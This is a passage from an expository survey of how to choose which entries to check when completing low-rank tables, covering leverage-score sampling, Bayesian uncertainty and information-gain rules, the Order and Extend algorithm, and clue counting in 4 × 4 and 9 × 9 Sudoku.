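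A 100 × 100 table shows why. It has a 2 × 2 block of 1s in the top-left corner, a 98 × 98 block of 1s in the bottom-right corner, and zeros everywhere else, so its rank is 2. The rows and columns of the small block have scores of 25, and those of the large block have scores of about 0.5. If the checker reads each cell with probability 10%, it misses both non-zero cells in a given row of the small block 81% of the time. Those two entries could then be any equal pair of numbers, because the rank would still be at most 2. A row of the large block has 98 non-zero cells, so the checker will almost certainly read some of them.

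The zeros need checking too, because a large-block row's cells in the first two columns could hold any equal pair of numbers if nobody reads them.

With leveraged sampling, the checker can read 10% of the large block and all of the small block and the zeros. These roughly 1,360 checks almost always determine the table. Sampling in proportion to the size of the entries gives every 1 the same chance of being read. The checker needs at least three of the small block's four cells, so it must read about 90% of all the 1s, or 8,650 cells, to get them with 95% probability. Size is therefore a poor guide to which cells matter, even if the checker knows the sizes in advance.

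The theorem has several restrictions, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It covers square tables of rank r, where r is at least 2, with at most r different limits on the row scores and r on the column scores, all within a certain range. It shows only that some table with scores within these limits is hard, and other tables with equally uneven scores can be easy. For example, the table with rows of 10 and ninety-nine 1s has no zeros, so any set of checks that links all its rows and columns determines it, however few fall in the first column. The theorem also assumes independent checks, so it doesn't apply to adaptive plans or to plans that deliberately put a check in every row.

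### Reading a few whole rows to get the scores

Chen and colleagues give two ways to get the leverage scores of a table that the checker hasn't seen.

The first method works when the column space has low coherence μ₀, whatever the coherence of the row space. The checker picks each row with probability on the order of μ₀ r log n / n and reads the chosen rows in full. With high probability these rows span the whole row space. Since leverage scores depend only on the space, the column scores computed from these rows are exact. The checker then uses μ₀ in place of every row score and samples the remaining cells by the rule. This takes on the order of μ₀ rn log² n checks in total. In the table with rows of 10 and ninety-nine 1s, a single row gives every column's score.

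Leverage sampling isn't really needed at this point if the data are noise-free, because the checker could infer the other rows by applying the span test with rows and columns swapped.

The method also depends on the assumption about the column space. In the two-block table, ten rows picked at random include a row of the small block only 19% of the time. The other 81% of the time, the first two columns look empty, and the checker gives them scores of zero instead of the true 25.

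### Estimating the scores from a uniform sample

The other way makes no assumption about which space is coherent, but Chen and colleagues have no proof that it works. It splits a budget of m checks into two phases:

1. Spend a share β of the budget on cells chosen uniformly at random. Put zeros in the unread cells, find the best rank-r approximation of the result, and compute that approximation's leverage scores.
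2. Spend the rest of the budget on new cells, chosen in proportion to the sum of the estimated row and column scores. Then run nuclear norm minimisation on all the checks together.

They tested this on 500 × 500 tables of rank 5. They made each table by multiplying two matrices of random normal numbers, then scaling row i and column i by i^(−α). At α = 0 the leverage scores are nearly even, and at α = 1 the table is about as coherent as possible. At α = 0.7 the scaling makes entries in the first row about 77 times as large as those in the last. They used two-thirds of the budget for the uniform phase, and counted a budget as sufficient if the relative error was at most 0.01 in at least 95% of trials.

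Sampling by the true scores took roughly 10n log n checks at every value of α, or about 31,000. This is 12% of the table and about six times the number of free parameters. Sampling by the estimated scores took almost the same number up to α = 0.7. Uniform sampling did well on the more even tables, but the number of checks it needed rose quickly beyond α = 0.6. Two-phase versions that used the estimated size of each entry, or its square, in place of the scores had the same pattern.

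Sampling about two-thirds of the entries uniformly and choosing the rest by estimated leverage scores required the fewest checks, though any uniform share from half to 80% did about as well. Even when 90% of the checks were uniform, choosing the last 10% by estimated scores was much better than sampling everything uniformly. For a film service, this would mean paying a small fraction of users to rate a few selected films.

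Chen and colleagues also added random noise with a magnitude of 10% or 20% of the table's magnitude. The two-phase method's error was almost as small as the error from sampling by the true leverage scores, and uniform sampling did much worse. This is an advantage over the exact span test, which needs a threshold to handle noise. However, the tables were all synthetic, with the same smooth decay in their rows and columns, and the procedure was given the correct rank.

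### One non-zero entry

The uniform phase can fail to find any nonzero entry. In an n × n table that is zero except for a single 1, the row and column containing the 1 each have a score of n, and every other row and column has a score of zero. A checker who knew the scores could read that row and column with 2n − 1 checks, but would already know from the scores where the 1 is.

Without the scores, even an adaptive checker has to read every entry in the worst case. Suppose a checker follows a fixed plan on a table that is all zeros. Every answer is 0, so the plan leads to a fixed list of cells. If a cell that isn't on the list held a 1 instead, the checker would get the same answers and infer the same table, so it would be wrong for at least one of the two tables. Choosing cells at random doesn't avoid the problem. With k checks in an n × n table, there must be some cell that the checker reads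 with probability at most k/n², and the 1 could be there. In a 500 × 500 table, the 31,000 checks that were enough in the experiment would find it at most about 12% of the time.

When the nonzero entries are spread over even a small block, choosing checks based on earlier results can take far fewer checks than uniform sampling. Suppose a 500 × 500 table is 0 except for a 10 × 10 block of 1s in unknown rows and columns, and the checker knows that the rank is 1. Random checks hit the block once in 2,500 tries on average. After the first hit, the checker reads the rest of that row and column, which takes 998 more checks and determines the table. Uniform sampling has to hit every row of the block at least once, and a uniform sample of 23% of the table, or 57,500 cells, still misses at least one of the ten rows more often than not.

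### A proof for moderately coherent tables

Finding the important rows and columns can take far fewer checks than recovering the table. *MC2* (Eftekhari, Wakin and Ward, 2018) uses this to prove that a two-phase procedure can beat uniform sampling.

The uniform phase reads each cell with probability p. A row's estimated leverage score is κ²n times its share of the sum of squares of all the entries read, where κ is the *condition number*, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest non-zero one. If all the singular values are equal, κ is 1 and the leverage score is exactly n times the row's share of the sum of squares in the full table. Column scores are estimated the same way. The second phase samples by the rule, but with probabilities three times as high as before to allow for errors in the estimates.

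The proof needs good estimates only for the largest scores. Rows and columns with small scores already get enough checks from the uniform sampling, so their estimates can be poor. Even the estimates for large scores can be rough, since the rule tolerates an estimate as low as a third of the true value.

The expected total is at most 2pn² plus a term on the order of κ² rn log² n. If κ² is no larger than the coherence, this is at most a constant factor larger than the bound for uniform sampling. It is much smaller if the table is moderately coherent and only a few scores are large.

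For example, suppose a million × million table of rank 5 has equal singular values and a coherence of √(n/r), or about 450 out of a maximum of 200,000. Suppose also that its i-th largest leverage score is at most the largest divided by i^1.5. Ignoring constants and the dependence on the chance of failure, the bound for the two-phase method is about 0.1% of the table, compared with 43% for uniform sampling. At the maximum coherence, both bounds are essentially the whole table, which is unavoidable, as the example of a single non-zero entry shows.

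The proof's weak point is its dependence on the condition number κ. For tables whose scores fall quickly, the bound grows with κ⁴, and the checker must know both κ and how fast the scores fall to choose p. Eftekhari and colleagues think the fourth power is pessimistic, and in their tests the error in the estimated scores grew at worst with κ².

The two-block table has singular values 98 and 2, so κ is 49. Each row of the small block contributes 2 to the total sum of squares of 9,608. Its estimated score would be 0.02 without the factor of κ², but its true score is 25. Multiplying by κ² raises the estimate to about 50, safely above the true score. But it also raises the estimates for the large block to about 2,400, so the checker reads the whole table.

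In practice the checker has a fixed budget, and a factor like κ that applies equally to every cell does not change how that budget is divided, so Eftekhari and colleagues dropped κ from their tests. They used twelve 100 × 100 tables of rank 5, with half of the budget in each phase. Splits of one to three and three to one gave similar results.

On all eight tables made by a scaling like Chen and colleagues' power law, the two-phase method beat uniform sampling, even when κ was 100. On the block tables, when κ was 1, the two-phase method did better on the coherent table but worse on the one with even scores, where the first phase had no differences in leverage to detect. When κ was 100, uniform sampling generally did better on both, because poor leverage estimates directed checks to the wrong entries. Targeted sampling can therefore do worse than uniform sampling, and the checker may not know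 κ beforehand.

*Model-free Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning via Leveraged Entry-wise Matrix Estimation* (Stojanovic, Jedra and Proutiere, 2024) applies the two-phase idea to noisy checks. Its tables hold the long-run value of each action in each situation, and a program can only estimate an entry by repeated trials. The program uses half of its budget to sample entries uniformly and estimate the leverage scores. It uses the other half to sample a few rows and columns chosen using those scores, then infers the rest of the table from them.

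Their guarantee limits the error in every entry, whereas most earlier guarantees for coherent tables limit only the overall error. The number of checks depends on the table's *spikiness*, not its coherence. Spikiness is the size of the largest entry divided by the root mean square of all entries. A table with one non-zero entry has the largest possible spikiness, n. The two-block table has a spikiness of only 1.02, although its coherence is 25 out of a maximum of 50. But the number of checks also grows with κ⁴, which is about 5.8 million for the two-block table.

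## Checking the entries that are uncertain or undetermined

Leverage scores apply to whole rows and columns, but a checker can also score each unread entry separately. It can fit a probabilistic model to the values read so far and check the entries whose predicted values are most uncertain. Alternatively, it can work out which entries are already determined by those it has checked, and read a new one only when it can't determine any more.

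### Posterior variance

In Bayesian matrix factorisation, each row has r hidden numbers, u, and each column has r hidden numbers, v. An entry is the sum of the products of matching numbers, u·v, plus noise. The model starts with a normal distribution for the hidden numbers, and each check narrows it. An entry's *posterior variance* is the variance of its predicted value after the checks so far. *Uncertainty sampling* means checking the entry with the highest posterior variance, updating the model and repeating.

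The arithmetic is easiest when the column numbers are already known and only one row is new. Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*, study a case like this. Many people have already answered a survey, and a new respondent should have to answer only a few of its questions. Let Λ be the precision matrix of the respondent's hidden numbers, which is the inverse of their covariance matrix, and let α be 1 divided by the noise variance. After the respondent answers question j, Λ becomes

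Λ + α v_j v_jᵀ.

The posterior variance of the answer to question k, leaving out the noise, is v_kᵀ Λ⁻¹ v_k.

Suppose a new viewer has two hidden tastes, one for action and one for comedy. Each has variance 1, and so does the noise in her ratings. Her rating of a film with weights (2, 0) depends only on her taste for action, so it raises the precision of that taste from 1 to 5 and lowers its variance to 0.2. The checker can then ask about another action film, with weights (3, 0), or a comedy, with weights (0, 1). Uncertainty sampling picks the action film because its posterior variance is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, compared with 1 for the comedy. But rating the action film would only cut the variance of her taste for action from 0.2 to about 0.07, while rating the comedy would cut the variance of her taste for comedy from 1 to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues choose the question that leaves the smallest total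 variance in the hidden tastes, which here is the comedy.

The formula for Λ does not include the respondent's ratings. The checker can work out the whole order of questions before she answers any of them, and every respondent gets the same order, so this is a passive plan. The order would depend on the answers only if the model treated them as something other than normally distributed numbers, such as ordered categories.

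### The most uncertain entry may not be the best check

Suppose a table has ten unread entries. Entry A has variance 1 and is independent of the rest. The other nine each have variance 0.8, and each pair of them has a correlation of 0.9. The total variance is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2.

Checking A removes 1.0 of variance. Checking one of the nine removes its own 0.8 plus 0.81 (0.9²) of the variance of each of the other eight, which adds 8 × 0.648. That totals about 5.98, even though this entry was less uncertain than A.

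After that check, the other eight entries in the group have a variance of only 0.152 each. A second check in the group would remove about 0.39, so A is now the best choice. With a budget of two checks, both rules read A and one of the nine. The order matters when the budget is smaller or there are more entries like A. With five such entries, uncertainty sampling would check all five first and remove 5.0 in total, less than a single check in the group removes.

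The best check also depends on its purpose. If every entry has to be right, someone must check A, because nothing else in the table gives any information about it. Sutherland, Poczos and Schneider (2013), in *Active Learning and Search on Low-Rank Matrices*, separate three aims: learning the model, predicting the unread entries, and finding as many "positive" entries as possible, such as drugs that act on a given target. They estimate the posterior distribution over models and use it to choose different checks for each aim.

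Concentrating on whatever is most uncertain can even be worse than choosing at random. Zhang and colleagues describe simulations by Mulder and van der Linden (2009) of adaptive tests, which choose each question to measure a person's abilities. Rules that reduced the overall uncertainty about the abilities did better than choosing questions at random, but a rule that always tried to reduce the largest variance in any one direction did worse.

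### Entropy and information gain

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible values have probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a value that is certain has an entropy of 0. The *information gain* of a check is the expected fall in entropy. Gong, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2019), in *Icebreaker*, use the gain in information about the model's parameters θ to choose single entries of a table. Let X be the values read so far and x the entry under consideration. The gain is

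H(θ | X) − E[H(θ | X, x)] = H(x | X) − E[H(x | θ, X)].

Computing the left side requires refitting the model for every possible value of every entry, while the right side takes much less computation because it needs only predictions from the current model. The first term on the right is the total uncertainty about the entry, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the checker knew θ exactly.

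Suppose two models are equally likely, and one gives a 90% chance of "yes" for an entry while the other gives 10%. The entry has an entropy of 1 bit, but only 0.47 bits under either model alone, so checking it gains an average of 0.53 bits of information about which model is right. If both models give a 50% chance, the entropy is also 1 bit, but the gain is zero because the uncertainty is all noise. Telling these cases apart requires a good estimate of the noise. Houlsby, Hernandez-Lobato and Ghahramani (2014), in *Cold-start Active Learning with Robust Ordinal Matrix Factorization*, say that the performance of this kind of selection depends strongly on accurate estimates of both the noise and the uncertainty in the parameters. Their model lets the noise level vary.

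When the noise is the same everywhere, the second term is equal for every entry, so choosing by information gain is equivalent to uncertainty sampling. In the viewer's case, the action film would again be the choice. In the ten-entry example, both methods choose A. If the checks are exact and the values have a fixed precision, checking an entry reduces the entropy of the whole set by the entropy of that entry. A has the largest variance, so it also has the largest entropy, by about 0.16 bits.

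The answer changes if we count only what a check reveals about the *other* entries. Checking A reveals nothing about them, while checking one of the nine reveals about 1.6 bits. *Active learning for large-scale factor analysis* (Silva and Carin, 2012) uses this quantity, the mutual information between the checked and unchecked entries. The quantity is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns, as when the second check in the group of nine was worth much less than the first. Choosing one entry at a time is therefore provably close to the best possible choice.

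*Active learning for large-scale factor analysis* also proposes a method that checks the users and items whose hidden numbers have high posterior variances. On the Yahoo! Music ratings, this method had a slightly higher prediction error but needed far less computation.

### Disagreement among completions

A checker without a probabilistic model can run several completion methods on the same checked entries, then check the entry where their predictions differ most. Shayok Chakraborty and colleagues proposed this in *Active Matrix Completion* (2013), along with a related rule based on how stable the methods' predictions are.

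The 2 × 2 table with rows 1, 2 and 2, 4 shows how disagreement between methods can guide checking. If the 4 is unread, a method that requires rank 1 fills in a 4, while nuclear norm minimisation fills in a 1. These answers are far apart, so the checker reads the entry. If the 1 is unread instead, both methods fill in a 1 and the checker doesn't read it. Here the disagreement identifies the right entry to check. But methods that share a false assumption can agree on a wrong value, which gives the checker no reason to read the entry.

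In *Active Feature Acquisition with Supervised Matrix Completion*, Huang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2018) complete the table again with the same method after each round of checks, and next check the entries whose inferred values have varied most from round to round. Their tables hold measurements used to classify objects, and their completion method also uses the known class labels. On the largest of their six datasets, variance over the last four rounds was a better guide than variance over all rounds, probably because an entry that varied early on may have settled since.

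They compared this method with the two committee rules and with random checks. Each table started with 60% of its entries, and the checkers then read more in batches. The scores below are for the classifier trained on the completed table after 20% of the missing entries had been read. A score of 1 means the classifier ranks every positive example above every negative one, and guessing scores 0.5.

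| Dataset | Random | Committee disagreement | Committee stability | Variance over rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abalone | 0.860 | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0.863 |
| letter | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| image | 0.810 | 0.826 | 0.818 | 0.846 |
| chess | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| HillValley | 0.449 | 0.436 | 0.439 | 0.446 |
| HTRU2 | 0.972 | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.973 |

The committee rules gave a clear gain only on the image data. Huang and colleagues report seven stages of checking for each dataset, or 42 comparisons. Committee disagreement beat random checks in 18 of them, tied in 10 and lost in 14, and most of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The variance rule did better overall, but some of its lead comes from the completion method, which uses the class labels, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of choosing which entries to check.

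Ruchansky, Crovella and Terzi (2015), in *Matrix Completion with Queries*, reached a similar view of the committee approach. They note that Chakraborty and colleagues started with 50 to 60% of the entries known and still did not improve significantly on random checks. They also point out that Sutherland and colleagues used 10 × 10 tables in their main experiments, which provide little evidence about larger tables.

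### Order and Extend

Ruchansky and colleagues' own algorithm, Order and Extend, treats the table as a chain of small systems of equations and assigns no variances. In a table of rank r, once the checker knows the hidden numbers of r rows, checking a column's entries in those rows gives r equations for the column's r hidden numbers. Solved columns then help to solve more rows.

The checks again form a network that links rows to columns. A row or column can be solved once it has at least r links to rows and columns already solved. In the ratings table, r is 1. After reading the four corners and the centre, the checker can set Ana's hidden number to 1, because only products matter, and then solve for film 1, Cara and film 3 in turn. Ben is not linked to any of these, so the checker needs one more entry, such as his score for film 1. That gives Ben's number, and his score for film 2, already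 read, then gives film 2's number.

The order affects the number of checks. If the checker takes Ana, film 2, Ben, Cara, film 1 and film 3 in that order, film 2 has no link to Ana and needs a check, and Cara has no link to film 2 and needs another. This order requires two extra checks where one would be enough.

The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Find a good order. Take the row or column with the fewest links, put it last, remove it from the network, and repeat until none are left. Then move each row or column to just after the neighbour that supplies its r-th link, or after its last neighbour if it has r links or fewer.
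2. Go through the rows and columns in this order. If one has fewer than r links to those before it, check enough entries to make up the difference.
3. Test whether the resulting system is stable. If it isn't, look for one more entry that would stabilise it, and check that entry.
4. If no entry would help, move the row or column to the end of the order and come back to it later.

Steps 1 and 2 depend only on where the checks are, so the values matter only from step 3 onwards.

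A system can have enough equations and still give a poor answer. Suppose r is 2 and two solved rows have hidden numbers (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). In one column their entries are 2 and 2.1, so the column's hidden numbers are (1, 1). If noise turns the 2.1 into 2.2, the solution becomes (0, 2). Adding an equation from a very different row reduces this error. If a third row has hidden numbers (1, −1) and its entry in this column is 0, the least-squares solution with the same noise is about (1.02, 1.03).

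Ruchansky and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a *local condition number*. Let A hold the hidden numbers of the solved rows, t the entries in the column, and y the solution. Then

ℓ = ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖t‖ / ‖y‖.

In the example ℓ is about 42, so a small relative error in the entries can produce a relative error up to 42 times as large in the solution. If the entries were 1 and −1 instead, the same two rows would give ℓ ≈ 1. The ordinary condition number would be 42 in both cases because it depends only on A. In tests, Ruchansky and colleagues found that the ordinary condition number flagged too many systems, and using it led to more checks and larger errors at every threshold from 5 to 100.

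The checker chooses the extra entry by trying each solved row in turn. To avoid reading every candidate entry, it fills in a random value typical of that row and column and computes ℓ. It then reads only the entry that gave the lowest ℓ.

The paper counts a system as unstable if ℓ is at least 1. But y = A⁻¹t, so ‖y‖ can't exceed ‖A⁻¹‖‖t‖, and ℓ is always at least 1. The rule as written would flag every system, so the paper's program presumably computes something slightly different from the formula.

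### Results on nine datasets

Ruchansky and colleagues tested Order and Extend on film and joke ratings, internet traffic, network delays and a photograph. They started each table with a random set of entries, usually 30 to 50% of the parameter count, and then let the algorithm choose more to observe. For comparison, they gave two standard completion methods, LmaFit and OptSpace, the same number of extra entries chosen at random. They measured relative error, the magnitude of the error divided by the magnitude of the table, so filling in zeros everywhere gives an error of 1.

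For the delays between 116 machines, Order and Extend reached an error of 0.24 with about 2,000 extra checks, while LmaFit still had an error of 0.33 with 4,000. For one of the traffic tables, Order and Extend had an error of 0.50 with about 13,000 extra checks, and both standard methods had errors of more than 0.8 with 26,000. An error of 0.50 is still large, and 0.8 is not much better than filling the table with zeros. The gap between the methods was smallest for the photograph, which is further from having low rank.

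Order and Extend got its most impressive results on three tables whose true values are mostly unknown. To have something to check against, Ruchansky and colleagues filled the gaps with zeros and replaced each table with the nearest table of rank 40. The algorithm recovered these rank-40 tables almost perfectly with close to the minimum number of checks. For the Netflix table of 48,019 users and 8,885 films, the minimum is about 2.3 million entries, or 0.5% of the table. However, the rank-40 tables have exactly the structure that the algorithm assumes, and real ratings don't fit it exactly.

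These comparisons change both the completion method and the choice of checks. Ruchansky and colleagues also kept their own solver and order and changed only how the solver chose an entry when it got stuck. Choosing at random, or by how many entries the row and column already had, was consistently and significantly worse than their own rule. This is better evidence that the choice of entries matters, although they give no figures for it.

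When the budget runs out, Order and Extend leaves the unsolved entries blank, while LmaFit always fills in the whole table. With a small budget, Order and Extend's version of the photograph has white patches, while LmaFit's is complete but blurred. The blanks show exactly which entries the checks have not determined. A Bayesian model predicts those entries too, and their posterior variance depends partly on the model's prior. If the prior is too narrow, an undetermined entry can have a low variance and never be checked.

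### Starting with few checks

Uncertainty estimates are least reliable when there is little data, which is also when good choices would help most. Jin and Si (2004), in *A Bayesian Approach toward Active Learning for Collaborative Filtering*, tested this on two film-rating datasets. Their model describes each user as a mixture of 5 user types in one dataset and 10 in the other. Each test user started with three ratings, and the program asked for five more, one at a time.

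Two of Jin and Si's rules computed entropy from only the single best-fitting model. One tried to identify the user's type, and the other tried to make the predicted ratings more certain. Both did consistently worse than asking about random films. On the larger dataset, the second rule reduced the average error from 1.15 to 1.03 rating points, while the first hardly changed it. Jin and Si say the first rule pushes the estimate towards a single type, although most users are a mixture of types.

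The other problem is that three ratings can't determine 5 or 10 parameters, so the best-fitting model may be far from the true one. Jin and Si illustrate this with a classifier whose true boundary is vertical, but whose first four examples suggest a horizontal one. The checker then asks about points near the horizontal line, and the answers do little to correct it. Jin and Si instead average over all the models that fit the ratings, weighted by their probability, and choose the film expected to move the estimate closest to the truth. This beat random choice on both datasets. They assumed that users could rate any film, but in practice people haven't seen most of them, so asking about popular films is a common baseline.

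Gong and colleagues start with no data. They use a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights, which lets them base the information gain on many possible models. They report clear improvements over several other methods on standard benchmarks, film recommendations and medical data.

Order and Extend can also start with an empty table by reading r full rows and r full columns. This requires knowing the correct rank, r, and it fails if the chosen rows or columns aren't linearly independent, as with rows 2 and 3 of the 4 × 6 table.

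### Outliers and wrong models

Uncertainty sampling favors checking an entry that is unlike the rest of the table, such as A, because checking other entries does not reduce its variance. These checks are useful if A itself matters, but they do not help infer the other entries.

A solver that uses close to the minimum number of checks is vulnerable to a wrong reading. Suppose the checker reads Ana's three scores, Ben's score for film 2 and Cara's score for film 1, but misreads Ana's 2 as a 1. Ben's and Cara's rows then both come out as 4, 4, 12, so three of the four inferred scores are wrong, and there is no redundant check to reveal the mistake. In a long chain of systems, a single unstable one can likewise spoil many that come after it. A Bayesian model spreads the effect of a bad reading over more of the data, provided there are enough checks and the noise level is about right.

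Both approaches need roughly the right rank. Bayesian models also need a reasonable noise level and starting distribution, and their variances don't reliably show when these are wrong. In the survey model of Zhang and colleagues, the variances don't depend on what the answers are, so an answer that contradicts the model lowers them as much as one that fits. Testing whether the variances match the actual errors requires checks chosen for that purpose.

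Uncertainty sampling can also fail when the model's inputs leave out too much information. Yu and Suchow (2023), in *Actively Learning a Bayesian Matrix Fusion Model with Deep Side Information*, predicted people's first impressions of computer-generated faces using neural-network descriptions of the faces and traits. When they cut these descriptions from several hundred numbers to 32 or 16, uncertainty sampling did not find informative entries at any sample size.

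### When the gain over random checks disappears

With the full descriptions, Yu and Suchow found that checking the most uncertain ratings helped, but only early on. Their data contain over a million ratings of 1,000 faces on 34 traits, on a scale from 0 to 100. They checked ratings in small batches, choosing those with the highest predicted standard deviation. Within the first 10,000 ratings, the typical error fell from 32.1 to 27.8 points, about 1 point lower than with random checks. By about 28,000 ratings, both methods had an error of about 25.8 points, because by then a random sample also contained enough information.

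The gain also depended on batch size. Batches of 8 worked best, while batches of 5 were unstable and sometimes did worse than random checks. Another rule, which picked entries to cover the range of faces and traits as evenly as possible, did no better than random checks at either batch size.

Choosing entries by posterior variance also takes more computing, since the model needs refitting after every batch. Yu and Suchow tested whether that time would be better used for a more careful fit to random data, training on 350 of 1,000 ratings. With about 36 minutes of computing each, targeted checks had an error of 26.2 points and random checks had an error of 27.7. Order and Extend does not refit a model for the whole table, and it can test each candidate entry with a quick update. It still took about 80,000 seconds on the Netflix table, compared with 11,000 for LmaFit and 200,000 for OptSpace,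 neither of which had to choose entries.

The price of the checks themselves may matter more. Huang and colleagues gave each kind of measurement a random price from 1 to 10 and divided each entry's score by its price. This did better than ignoring prices, and a search that traded off a batch's total score against its total price did better still. Panish and Villani illustrate a simpler rule in their 2025 survey. They score an entry by the unread share of its row and column, then divide by its price. The score doesn't depend on the entries' values, so with fixed prices the checker can plan every check in advance. They do not claim that the rule recovers a table more accurately than random checks.

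## Choosing clues that rule out the most remaining solutions

In a puzzle with a few symbols and strict rules, a checker can choose which cell to read without computing posterior variances. It can count the solutions that still fit and read the cell likely to rule out the most of them. A 4 × 4 Sudoku is small enough to do this by hand. Below, r2c3 means the cell in row 2, column 3.

### From 288 grids to one

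Sourendu Gupta counts the finished grids block by block in *Shi Doku*, a web page of the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research. The top-left block can hold its four digits in 24 orders. Suppose it holds 1 2 over 3 4. The top-right block then needs 3 and 4 in its upper row and 1 and 2 in its lower row, each pair in either order, so it has four arrangements. The bottom-left block also has four. Of the 16 combinations, four leave no legal value for some cell in the last block. For example, with 3 4 over 2 1 at the top right and 4 1 over 2 3 at the bottom left, r3c3 has 4 and 1 in its row and 3 and 2 in its column. The other 12 each have one completion, so there are 24 × 12 = 288 grids.

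Checking r1c1 leaves 72 grids whichever digit it contains, because the four digits are interchangeable. If it contains 1, the possible results of a second check are as follows.

| Second check | Grids left if it shows 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average left | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1c2, in the same row | none, 24, 24, 24 | 24 | 1.58 bits |
| r2c3, in an adjacent block | 36, 12, 12, 12 | 24 | 1.79 bits |
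| r4c4, in the opposite block | 18, 18, 18, 18 | 18 | 2 bits |

r2c3 shows a 1 half the time because the 1 in the top-right block can't be in row 1, which leaves only r2c3 and r2c4. The best choice is r4c4 by any measure, and the other three cells of its block do equally well. The other two rows of the table are harder to rank. They leave the same number of grids on average, but r2c3 gains more information, while r1c2 never leaves more than 24 grids.

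Suppose r4c4 shows 2. The best third check is r2c3 or its mirror image r3c2, and r2c3 splits the 18 grids 6/6/3/3. If it shows 3, these three grids remain:

```
1 3 2 4     1 3 2 4     1 3 2 4
4 2 3 1     4 2 3 1     2 4 3 1
2 1 4 3     2 4 1 3     4 2 1 3
3 4 1 2     3 1 4 2     3 1 4 2
```

The three remaining grids have 1, 4 and 2 in r3c2, so reading that cell as the fourth check identifies the grid. If r2c3 had shown 1 or 2, six grids would have remained, too many for one check with four possible answers to separate. Some check always splits those six into three pairs, and a fifth check then identifies the grid. The same is true if r4c4 shows 1. With good choices, a quarter of the grids take four checks and the rest take five.

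### The setter and the questioner

The person reading these cells is a questioner who has to find the grid, unlike a puzzle setter, who already knows it and only has to choose clues that rule out every other grid.

The setter needs fewer cells than the questioner. Gupta's page gives counts, made with Ed Russell, of the 4 × 4 puzzles with a unique solution. Up to symmetry, there are two kinds of finished grid. Each grid of one kind has 12 four-clue puzzles, and each grid of the other has 128, so four clues are enough for any grid. No puzzle works with three. A questioner can't always finish in four, because four questions with four possible answers each can distinguish only 4⁴ = 256 cases, fewer than the 288 possible grids. The setter avoids this limit by choosing different cells for different grids.

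The gap is larger in a 9 × 9 Sudoku. There are about 6.7 × 10²¹ finished grids, so any plan needs at least 23 checks in the worst case. But McGuire, Tugemann and Civario (2012), in *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku*, show that the smallest puzzle with a unique solution has 17 clues.

A set of clues that fits only one object in a class is called a *teaching set*, or certificate. Goldman and Kearns defined the *teaching dimension* of a class as the number of clues a teacher needs for its hardest member, according to *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (2016). For a class C,

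TD(C) = max over c in C of the size of the smallest teaching set for c.

The teaching dimension of the 4 × 4 grids is 4. The questioner's plan is a *decision tree*, which branches at each answer. Its longest branch has length 5, which is the number of questions needed in the worst case. The answers along any branch form a teaching set for the object at its end, so the longest branch can't be shorter than the teaching dimension.

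The questioner may need many more checks than the setter needs clues. Suppose a row of 1,000 cells has 0s up to some point and 1s after it. The setter needs to reveal only the last 0 and the first 1, while the questioner needs ten checks using binary search. If a 500 × 500 table is known to be all 0s except for a single 1, the setter needs one clue, but the questioner may have to read 249,999 cells.

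The *extended teaching dimension* better reflects how many queries a questioner needs, and Hegedüs showed that the two numbers are closely related. It also counts the clues needed to narrow the class down to at most one member when the answers come from an object outside the class. In the last example, that object is the table with no 1s, and narrowing the class down takes 249,999 zeros.

Knowing the answer doesn't always help much, though. Eppstein and Zhang (2026), in *Sudoku Grids That Require Many Clues*, find that nearly all large n² × n² grids (ordinary Sudoku has n = 3) need at least n⁴ − O(n⁴/log n) of their n⁴ cells as clues. They get this bound by comparing the number of grids with the number of possible puzzles. Each grid needs its own puzzle, so m clues can be enough for every grid only if there are at least as many m-clue puzzles as grids.

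Without its lower-order terms, their inequality implies that the setter can leave out at most about 3.2/log₂ n of the cells. This bound rules nothing out for grids smaller than 81 × 81, but it implies that most million × million grids need clues in at least 68% of their cells. Some grids need far fewer, and Eppstein and Zhang cite a result that clues in a quarter of the cells can be enough.

### Sets of cells that need a clue

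The finished grid from the first Sudoku example has rows 1234, 3412, 2143 and 4321. Swapping the 1s and 3s where the first two rows cross columns 1 and 3 gives another legal grid, so a puzzle needs a clue in at least one of those four cells to have this grid as its only solution. McGuire and colleagues call a set of cells *unavoidable* if its contents can be rearranged, with the rest of the grid unchanged, to give a different legal grid.

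Every unavoidable set must contain a clue. The first two rows contain another such set in columns 2 and 4, and the last two rows contain two more. These four sets don't overlap, so the grid needs at least four clues. The puzzle given earlier has one clue in each set, at r1c1, r2c4, r3c3 and r4c2.

There are 256 ways to choose one cell from each of the four sets. The columns contain four more sets, such as the 1s and 2s where rows 1 and 3 cross columns 1 and 2. Only 24 of the 256 choices also hit all of those. One of the 24 is the main diagonal, but its clues are all 1s and 4s, so swapping every 2 with every 3 would give another solution. Only 12 choices hit every unavoidable set, and these are the grid's four-clue puzzles.

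In general, a set of clues determines the grid exactly when it includes a cell from every unavoidable set, because the cells where two legal grids differ form such a set. A setter who doesn't look for these sets might start with the full grid and delete clues until removing any other would allow a second solution, but this can leave more clues than the minimum. For the kind of grid with 12 four-clue puzzles, TIFR lists 284 puzzles in which every clue is necessary, of which 256 have five clues and 16 have six.

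McGuire and colleagues used unavoidable sets to prove that no 9 × 9 puzzle has 16 clues. There are about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 16 cells of a grid, and about 5.5 billion grids that differ by more than symmetry, so trying every choice was out of the question. For each grid, their program did the following:

1. Find the unavoidable sets of up to 12 cells. A typical grid has about 360.
2. List every choice of 16 cells that hits all of these sets.
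3. Run each choice through a Sudoku solver, in case a larger unavoidable set allows a second solution.

The second step took about 95% of the time. The program shortened it by looking for unavoidable sets that don't overlap. If three of these sets still have no clue and only two clues are left, no placement can work. The search took about 800 processor-years, compared with an estimated more than 300,000 for the first program.

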